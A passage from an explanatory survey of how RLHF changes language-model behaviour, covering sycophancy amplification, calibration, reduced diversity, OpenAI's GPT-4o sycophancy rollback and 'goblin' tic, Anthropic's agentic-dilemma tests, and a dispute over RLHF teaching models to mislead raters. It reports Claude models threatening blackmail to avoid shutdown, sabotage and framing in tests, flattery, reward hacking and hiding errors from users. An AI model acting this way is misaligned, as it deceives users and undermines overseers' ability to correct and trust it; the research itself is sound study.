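Sharma and colleagues also tracked sycophancy in Claude 2 during its reinforcement learning. The model became more likely to tailor feedback to what the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. It already did both when this training began. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-n sampling with an earlier model, repeating mistakes and giving in to a suggested answer both became less common as n rose to 32.

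Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show why stronger optimisation can work in either direction. Let p be the share of original answers that agree with a user's false claim. Let m₁ be the average of e^(reward/β), the factor by which the best policy reweights each answer, over the agreeing answers, and m₀ its average over the answers that correct the user. The new share of agreeing answers is

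p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

Sycophancy therefore rises if m₁ is larger than m₀. With light optimisation, this depends on which group has the higher average reward. With strong optimisation, a few answers with very high scores can dominate the average.

In an invented example, a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time before RLHF. The reward model gives every correction a score of 1. Nine out of ten agreeing answers are clumsy and score 0.5, while the tenth is charming and scores 2. Agreeing answers average 0.65, less than corrections, and at β = 1 the best policy agrees only 17% of the time. At β = 0.2 it agrees 79% of the time, nearly always in the charming way. A researcher who stopped after light training, at β = 1, would report that RLHF had reduced sycophancy.

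Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. For each question containing a mistake, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with these models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers applied best-of-n sampling, sycophancy increased with n on those questions and decreased on the rest. So the overall effect of more training on sycophancy depends on the mix of questions as well as on the reward model.

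They propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every answer that endorses a false claim. In the invented example at β = 0.2, subtracting 0.54 points would bring agreement back to 20%. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes as it does the reward model's.

### Preference data with no visible sycophancy

Removing flattering answers from the preference data may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Yet only 4% of the preference data had more than one turn, and the researchers found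 no example in the data of an assistant abandoning a correct answer.

The difference came from which models wrote the answers. In half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote all the preferred answers and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones. Developers build pairs this way because the larger model usually answers better. But it was also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in when challenged, and DPO seems to have made the student more likely to give in too.

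Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate. Fine-tuning directly on the preferred answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, which suggests that the contrast between the two models mattered more than the text of the preferred answers.

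Yang and colleagues reached a much milder conclusion about preference training. In nine comparisons covering three models and three tests, it increased sycophancy in only four, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one test of OLMo 3 7B, which Blank and colleagues also studied, the rate of abandoning correct answers rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. That test used mathematics and medical questions, followed by increasingly elaborate rebuttals, including citations. The model already gave way often before DPO, which left less room for an increase. Rates from different sycophancy tests are not comparable, and the size of a change also depends on the test.

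The two studies do agree that preference training slightly reduced how often Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers. Blank and colleagues then kept the model, training method and prompts the same, but replaced the answers in the preference data with answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. The rate more than doubled, so the choice of preference data determined whether training increased or reduced this form of sycophancy.

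### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often they are right. For example, answers given 80% probability should be right 80% of the time. *RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 survey, reports that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF can make their calibration worse.

Even a perfectly accurate reward can have this effect. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. If it chooses between them in those proportions, it will be right 52% of the time on average, because 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If it always chooses A, it will be right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore teaches it to put nearly all its probability on A, even though its evidence for A has not changed. (This concerns the probabilities behind the model's choices. A developer could still train it to write "I'm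 about 60% sure".)

Yao and colleagues measured answer probabilities in 13 checkpoints of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Post-training made the typical gap in log-probability between a model's two most probable answers two to twenty times as large. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets and by up to 17 on the fourth. On a general-knowledge test, the released models typically gave their most probable answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy.

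In OLMo 2, the lead grew at every stage of post-training. In Tülu 3, it grew through fine-tuning and DPO, then stopped growing. Larger models of up to 72 billion parameters showed the same kind of increase. This suggests that a small model can show the effect, though fine-tuning on examples accounts for some of it. Yao and colleagues did not vary the number of steps within a stage.

A larger lead can also hide sycophancy. Suppose a user's suggestion shifts the log-probabilities by 2 towards a wrong answer. A pretrained model that favours the right answer by 1 changes its answer, while a trained model that favours it by 4 does not, although the suggestion shifted both equally. Yao and colleagues found that when the suggestion came before the question, trained models changed their answers less often than pretrained ones, even though the suggestion shifted their log-probabilities no less.

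### Less varied answers

RLHF also makes a model's answers more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models after each stage of training. The RLHF models handled prompts unlike their training data better than the fine-tuned ones did, but their answers varied much less.

The usual reward scores one answer at a time, so it does not favour variety. Suppose a model has ten equally likely openings for a story, and the reward model scores one of them half a point above the rest. With a KL penalty weight of β = 1, the best policy uses that opening 15% of the time. At β = 0.2 it uses it 58% of the time, and two stories share an opening 35% of the time, compared with 10% before training. The loss of variety therefore grows with optimisation pressure, and making the reward model more accurate does not prevent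 it. Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment provides a real example, in which the model repeated an opening line.

Researchers disagree about how the KL penalty affects variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as the usual way to preserve some of the original variety, but also cites work that attributes the loss of variety to the penalty. Both claims have some basis. A stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model. But the standard KL divergence averages over the answers that the policy still gives, so dropping other answers adds little to the penalty. If a policy drops half of its equally likely answers, the divergence is only 0.69 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.14 points at β = 0.2.

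Other versions of the penalty preserve more variety, but the model matches people's preferences somewhat less well. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead adds a reward for novelty and recovers variety at similar quality. The loss of variety therefore results from the usual objective, and developers can reduce it.

RLHF is not the only cause of reduced variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in the next token from variety in whole answers, and finds that fine-tuning on examples and training on a reward affect the two differently. A model can vary its wording and still produce the same story each time. Different companies' assistants may also become similar because developers train on one another's outputs. Yang and colleagues note that much of the fine-tuning data for the open models they studied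 came from leading commercial models, which had themselves had preference training.

### Does RLHF select behaviours or create them?

Researchers interpret these changes in two ways. Some think the pretrained model can already produce every kind of answer an assistant gives, and RLHF makes some kinds more common. Others think RLHF gives the model tendencies it did not have before. If RLHF only makes existing kinds of answer more common, a developer could look for problems in the pretrained model before RLHF starts, but if it adds new tendencies, problems may appear only after training of a particular kind and length.

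The mathematics of the KL penalty suggests that RLHF selects among answers the model can already give. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by some factor, so an answer that starts with zero probability can never appear. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create one.

Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so RLHF can produce behaviour that looks new even if it only selects among outputs the reference model could already give. A policy that always gives an answer the reference model gave once in a million attempts has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from that model. OpenAI's most heavily optimised summarising policy reached about 250. Sampling the original model a few thousand times would probably miss a one-in-a-million behaviour, so in practice it would look new. With longer and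 less restricted training, there is less practical difference between selecting a behaviour and creating one.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. This is how training on unrelated preference pairs could make OLMo 3 more likely to give in when challenged. But the model already gave in 12% of the time before DPO, so training strengthened an existing tendency.

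Lambert broadly supports the selection view. He compares post-training to a Formula 1 team improving its car over a season while keeping much the same chassis and engine. But he rejects a stronger version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it a format. As a counterexample, he points out that pretrained models write long chains of reasoning after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and do better on a range of other reasoning tests. But the rewards in that training came from rule-based checks, so the result is weak evidence about what training on human preferences can create.

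Yao and colleagues found evidence for both views by separating two forms of sycophancy. The first is deferring to a claim that comes with the question. Every pretrained model did this, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger with a record of mistakes. The researchers checked ten such rankings in each model family on four question sets, and the rankings matched between the pretrained and released models in 196 of 200 cases.

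The second form is abandoning an answer when the user objects. Faced with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most pretrained models gave up no more than 20% of their correct answers, and almost none that they held firmly. Released models gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. This tendency was already there after fine-tuning on examples, and in Tülu 3, preference training then reduced it.

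Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked sycophancy across 741 checkpoints of 30 open models. They used short moral questions, such as whether it was wrong to put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had a user disagree with it. Most of the models already tended to give way before post-training. Post-training raised or lowered this tendency by a median of 0.11, on a scale where 1 would mean always giving way because of the user's disagreement.

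A "pretrained" model may already have been trained on instructions and example answers, because developers now mix them into the later part of pretraining. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of the user's pressure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of adding this data. Some of the behavior RLHF appears to select may therefore come from other companies' finished assistants, through these example answers.

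Huang and Cai found much stronger evidence of change in *which* questions a model gives way on under pressure. They tried to predict these questions for each released model from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for how those checkpoints answered without pressure. For six released models, predictions from the pretrained version removed at most 15% of the remaining error. Predictions from the model's own checkpoint after DPO removed 85 to 98%, while those from a model with the same pretraining but different post-training removed at most 44%. The pretrained version was a better guide for five models trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no fine-tuning on examples. Its predictions removed 33 to 94% of the error, so reinforcement learning alone seems to preserve more of the original pattern. Two assistants built on the same pretrained model can therefore give way about equally often,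 but on different questions.

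## How far rewarded behaviour spreads in deployed models

A company trains an assistant on many kinds of request and may reward different things in each. Behaviour rewarded in one kind of conversation can appear in others, or fail to appear where the company hoped it would. OpenAI and Anthropic have published cases of both in their own models. Outsiders can't repeat the companies' analyses because the reward signals and most of the training data are private.

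### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After two days of watching how people used it, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

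OpenAI usually builds an update like this by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. This one changed how OpenAI used feedback and memory and how fresh the data was, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

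Several changes that each look harmless could together make a model flatter users most of the time, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is equally likely to give an honest or a flattering answer before reinforcement learning, and the combined reward is 0.5 points higher for the honest answer. At β = 0.2, the best policy flatters 8% of the time. Now suppose that each of three changes cuts the honest answer's lead by 0.2 points. Any one of them raises flattery to 18%, which a developer might miss, or accept if answers also became more useful. All three together put the flattering answer 0.1 points ahead, and the best policy then flatters 62% of the time.

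It was reasonable to add the thumbs signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and they normally rate an answer before acting on it. OpenAI said in a shorter post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The blogger Willison (2025) found this first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

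Neither post gives the weight of any reward signal or the length of the training run. OpenAI does not report training the same model without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change that signal caused. OpenAI's explanation that a combination of changes was responsible is plausible, and it fits the laboratory evidence that people prefer responses partly for agreeing with them.

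### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

The new model's results on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the launch process.

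The A/B test had another weakness, because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs ratings, which it had just added to the reward. This has the same flaw as testing a policy with its own reward model, though OpenAI also looked at side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each model before release. Some of them said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the model because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

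OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It said it would consider adding a testing phase for volunteers. It also said it would revise how it used feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on users' ratings.

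This case is relevant to the premise that production reward models are much better than those in small demonstrations. OpenAI's primary reward signal may well have been excellent, but the finished model depended on all the signals combined, including one as simple as a click.

### A reward for sounding nerdy

In its first post on sycophancy, OpenAI also said users would be able to choose from several default personalities. It later offered one called "Nerdy", with a system prompt instructing the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an odd side effect of training for this personality.

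After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was already checking the model for verbal tics because users had complained that it was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. The increase did not look alarming at the time, but it was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that the mentions clustered in conversations with the Nerdy personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as other responses.

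A prompt that asks for playful language could explain some of this without training. To check whether the rewards had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that models had written during reinforcement learning. It compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with either word higher. OpenAI does not say how much higher, though RLHF can widen even a small advantage.

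OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, the creatures also became more common in answers without that prompt, by nearly the same relative proportion. A habit can spread this way to every kind of conversation and still be heavily concentrated in one. If mentions rose from 2% to 8% of Nerdy answers and from 0.025% to 0.1% of the others (invented figures), both rates would have quadrupled, but mentions would still be 80 times as common in Nerdy answers.

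OpenAI concluded that the evidence "suggests" the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. The matching growth in both rates supports this, but another part of training could have raised them together. Training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI does not report such a test.

### How the habit could feed itself

The reward also had an indirect route into other conversations, because OpenAI uses some model-written answers as fine-tuning data. The company describes a loop, which works like this:

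1. The Nerdy reward gives playful answers higher scores.
2. Some of those playful answers happen to contain "goblin" or "gremlin", and the update makes these words more likely along with everything else in the answer.
3. The policy uses the words more often in the next answers it samples.
4. Some of the sampled answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on these examples makes the model still more likely to use the words.

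Because of step 4, several short runs can together push a habit past the limit that a KL penalty sets for a single run. Suppose answers with goblins score 0.2 points more than equally good answers without them, and the penalty's coefficient β is 0.2. The best policy then uses goblins about 2.7 times as often as the reference model, however long the run lasts. But if that policy's answers become the fine-tuning data for the next model, the next reference model starts from the higher rate, and reinforcement learning multiplies it again. After three such rounds, a word that appeared in one answer in 1,000 appears in about one in 50. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used a KL penalty here, and a real fine-tuning set also contains other material, which would slow the growth.

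GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5. When OpenAI searched the model's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the fine-tuning data and how much from reinforcement learning.

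OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured these mentions and filtered creature words out of training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI gave the model a written instruction in Codex not to talk about such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

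It is fairly easy to build a filter for an unwanted word, but Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that filtering often works surprisingly badly for less visible traits. They studied a version of Google's Gemini trained only by supervised fine-tuning, which got confused about the date and was willing to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test. Both traits came largely from the teacher model that wrote its example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the traits, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not.

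Their result resembles that of Blank and colleagues, who found that preference data with no visible sycophancy made a model more sycophantic. Together, the two results suggest that OpenAI's loop could also pass on traits that are much harder to search for than the word "goblin". This is an inference, since OpenAI traced only the creature words.

### Chat training that did not reach agents

Anthropic had nearly the opposite problem, because it wanted good behaviour to spread from chat to other settings and this often didn't happen. The company tests its Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which the model works as an agent, using tools such as email to pursue a goal with little supervision. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4 models, threatened to reveal the affair.

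Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause. Most of the training meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary RLHF on chats, and it included no examples of an agent using tools. They write that this had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat, but was not enough for agents. They considered three explanations:

- the training for good behaviour had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour;
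- training for other abilities had generalised badly;
- the training for good behaviour had left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on patterns from pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues think the third explanation is largely right, and that the model treats the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in science fiction might. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although it misbehaved quite often in both cases. Another is that training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories did not target these dilemmas.

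They also ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller Claude model. Misbehaviour fell during training, including in the version that had received no special preparation, and they take this as evidence against the first two explanations. The evidence against the second is weaker because these runs used only harmlessness tasks, so they did not test whether reinforcement learning on coding or other abilities makes a model behave worse.

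The obvious fix was to train on similar dilemmas. The researchers generated thousands of them, kept only the transcripts in which the model refused to do anything unethical, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate across the three tests.

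| Added training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 22% |
| refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| refusals that explain the model's values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| a larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model ten thousand refusals in very similar situations removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. The researchers tried choosing the transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, but this worked even less well. They suspect that the preference model scored agents' actions poorly. A production reward model can therefore be good enough to train a popular chat assistant and still be unreliable in a setting that its training data hardly covered.

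Better results on these tests did not guarantee better behaviour elsewhere. On a broader automated assessment, the models trained on dilemmas did worse than the one trained on advice. Anthropic had also trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the dilemmas. Training directly on a test can hide a problem while leaving much of it unfixed.

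In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, similarly cautions that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post describes the team's plans, not an experiment, so this is an informed judgement from inside the company. Lindsey also cites real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers and attempts to cover up disallowed actions, as reasons to put more work into finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

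### Training that carried over

The last row of the table shows that training on chat examples can improve a model's behaviour as an agent. In those examples, a user faces an ethical problem and the model gives advice, with no tools and no dilemma of its own. Training on them improved the model's behaviour as an agent as much as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test.

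The quality of the advice in the training examples mattered a great deal, not just their focus on ethics. Claude wrote a first answer to each user, then rewrote it to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no added training.

Small changes to the reinforcement-learning tasks helped too. Kutasov and colleagues took chats in which a user makes a harmful request and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were useless for the request. They left the user's message unchanged. A model trained on a mixture that included these chats improved faster on the agent tests than one trained on the plain chats alone. The gain was small, but the training included no examples of the model working as an agent.

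Training on documents about the constitution and on positive stories had a larger effect. In one experiment it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning. This training came before RLHF and resembled pretraining, so the result provides little evidence about what preference rewards can do by themselves.

OpenAI has also reported wide effects from rewards. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic situations. Their models improved on dozens of tests of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including tests outside the subjects used in training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This result is compatible with Lindsey's judgement that alignment training often stays narrow, which allows for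 exceptions when developers design training to generalise.

Kutasov and colleagues note that they mostly used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning because it was faster, and that they mostly studied Anthropic's smaller and medium-sized models. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards if its training tasks encouraged it to.

### What might explain both

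Nobody has shown why goblins spread so easily when good conduct did not. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

Part of the contrast may come from how the companies measured the spread. OpenAI counted a rare word across a huge number of conversations, so it could detect a tiny change. Anthropic looked for the near absence of a behaviour that was common in its tests. A rise of 175% multiplies the odds of a rare word by about 2.75. Dividing the odds of blackmail by 2.75 would lower a rate of 65% only to 40%. That could be taken as a sign that the training had failed, even though the shift in odds is as large as the one that suggests training spread in OpenAI's case.

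Some of the goblin habit's spread outside the Nerdy personality needed no generalisation, because OpenAI was training directly on the habit once model-written answers entered the fine-tuning data. For Claude 4, there was no comparable flow of good examples from chat into work with tools.

Rewarded behaviour probably also spreads more easily between similar settings. A Nerdy chat and an ordinary chat differ by only a few lines of instructions, and a creature metaphor fits into either. Agent work looks quite different, with long system prompts, tool descriptions and no user waiting for a reply. Adding useless tools to harmlessness training helped, which supports this idea. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because training on advice chats worked at least as well as training on artificial dilemmas, which look much more like the agent tests.

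Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that the advice taught the model ethical reasoning instead of a list of correct actions. Their best evidence is the comparison between the two sets of examples, similar in size, in which the model always refused. Misbehaviour was about 3% after training on the set that explained the refusals, compared with 15% for the other. The explanations came from extra instructions that may also have changed the tone or care of the answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

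A related idea is that training changes the model's picture of what sort of assistant it is, which then affects its behaviour in many settings. This would explain the effect of changing the AI's name, and perhaps why a playful style spreads beyond one personality. Engels and Nanda list a version of this idea among seven possible reasons why filtering fails. They also list simpler ones, such as the filter missing mild examples of a trait, and say they still do not know which examples or features of the data carry the traits.

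Researchers have begun to replace such arguments with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. In the goblin case, such a measurement might separate the direct effect of the Nerdy reward from the effect of reusing the model's answers. OpenAI's published figures combine the two effects.

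## What small RLHF experiments can and cannot show

Most public evidence about why RLHF changes a model's behaviour comes from small models, because researchers can retrain them with one thing changed. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with GPT-4o, for example by retraining it without the thumbs-up reward. Researchers often cite one small-model experiment as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but a later attempt to build on it found faults serious enough to reverse part of the result.

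### More convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch, using two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model gets a question about a text of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

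The experiments used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models against three different rewards. For the reading test, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of earlier answers and arguments, and another on about 39,000 general comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. The third reward was given to programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

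Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged answers that the models had given before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes for each question, with the story in front of them, and the students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had written each answer.

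| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. With the task-specific reward model, the judges were wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 per row.

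After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a judge wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but it had a mistake that was easy to spot.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers. Correctness improved, and the judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This is better evidence about the cause than the table because it compares different rewards on the same tasks.

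### A reading test without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to extend this experiment and first repeated it, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). As in the original, reward rose during training while accuracy fell somewhat. But about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model supplied with the code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

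The likely reason is that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the cut and full stories, and it classified 86 to 88% of the cut ones as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. A policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the others would score only about 56 or 57%, so training could hardly have made the model more correct.

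The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's response but not the story, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then made three main changes. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. They replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before it chose an answer, whereas in the original it chose first and argued afterwards. They tested only the general reward model.

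| Run | Stories | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, repeated | cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | rose | fell somewhat |
| New model and reasoning first | cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | rose | stayed close to chance |
| New model, reasoning first, full stories | complete for both | rose | rose from 49% to 72% |

The run with full stories used 30,000 answers, not many more than the film-review tutorial's 25,600, and its policy was about the same size as the original policy. Neither longer training nor greater scale explains the large improvement. Some of the gain may come from better formatting, since the starting policy did no better than guessing even with the full story, and many of its responses early in training were cut off before reaching an answer.

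### What the re-run settles

The missing text largely explains why RLHF did not make the original model more correct, but it explains the reward hacking less fully. Chandna and colleagues write that the hacking they saw in simulation was "entirely due" to the missing text, but in the middle run the text was still missing and accuracy did not fall. The older model, or the fact that it answered before reasoning, must have contributed. They did not test those two factors separately.

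The middle run also doesn't rule out reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell while the reward rose, but Wen and colleagues' main finding was that answers became more convincing while correctness stayed about the same. A policy with a rising reward and accuracy close to chance could be producing more convincing answers in the same way. Checking this would require human judges, and the re-run had none.

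The retraining by Chandna and colleagues also covered only one of the three settings. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, which produced the 24-point rise reported in Wen and colleagues' abstract, although that model's input also lacked the story. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result. They ran so few experiments on the reading test partly because each took about three days on eight large graphics processors.

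Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because people short of time cannot check a long text either. They added that many developers still shorten texts to save computing power. The first point has some force, since reading 5,000 tokens in three minutes means about 1,250 words a minute, around five times a normal pace. But a judge, unlike the reward model, could look up a suspicious quotation in the story. Wen and colleagues also called their method a standard RLHF pipeline without mentioning the cuts, so readers could not tell how far it differed from what a company would do.

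Chandna and colleagues call the general risk plausible, and say that incentives to mislead have already affected production systems trained on users' feedback. They object mainly to the size of the reported effects, which they consider "likely significantly inflated".

### A mechanism and its size

Researchers can use a small experiment to show that a mechanism exists by changing one thing and seeing a behaviour appear or disappear. But the size of the effect also depends on conditions they chose, such as how much the raters could see, and those may be very different in production.

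*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) also gives the mechanism in this dispute a mathematical basis. When raters see only part of what the model did, RLHF favours whatever *looks* best to them. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a policy that is best by this standard but not truly best must make its results look better than they are, sacrifice real value to make a good impression, or both.

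One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. With invented numbers, suppose an installation has failed. Showing the error is worth 0 to the user, and hiding it is worth −0.5, because the user will discover the problem later. A successful installation would be worth 1. A user who sees no error and thinks there is a 60% chance that the installation worked will value the result at

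0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4.

Hiding the error therefore scores higher than showing it. If the two responses start out equally likely, the best policy at β = 0.2 hides the error 88% of the time. A more suspicious user, who thinks there is only a 20% chance of success, values the same clean screen at −0.2, and the best policy then hides the error 27% of the time. RLHF can teach a model to hide errors or to report them, depending on how trusting its raters are, and a developer cannot learn from the proof how trusting a real assistant's raters are.

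*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of what raters can see, and did so more directly than either side in the dispute over the reading test. It trained Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to advise simulated shoppers, who had to rely on the model for product information. When shoppers rated the advice immediately, their ratings rose during training, while the real value of their choices fell until they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

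In another version, the shoppers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before they rated the advice, and ratings and real value then rose together. The change in what raters saw explains the difference well, and a study with human participants also favoured this version. But the size of the fall in value in the first version is specific to an artificial shop where customers cannot check a specification for themselves.

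### When the size of an effect carries over

For a figure from a small experiment to be a fair estimate for a deployed assistant, the two should be similar in at least these respects:

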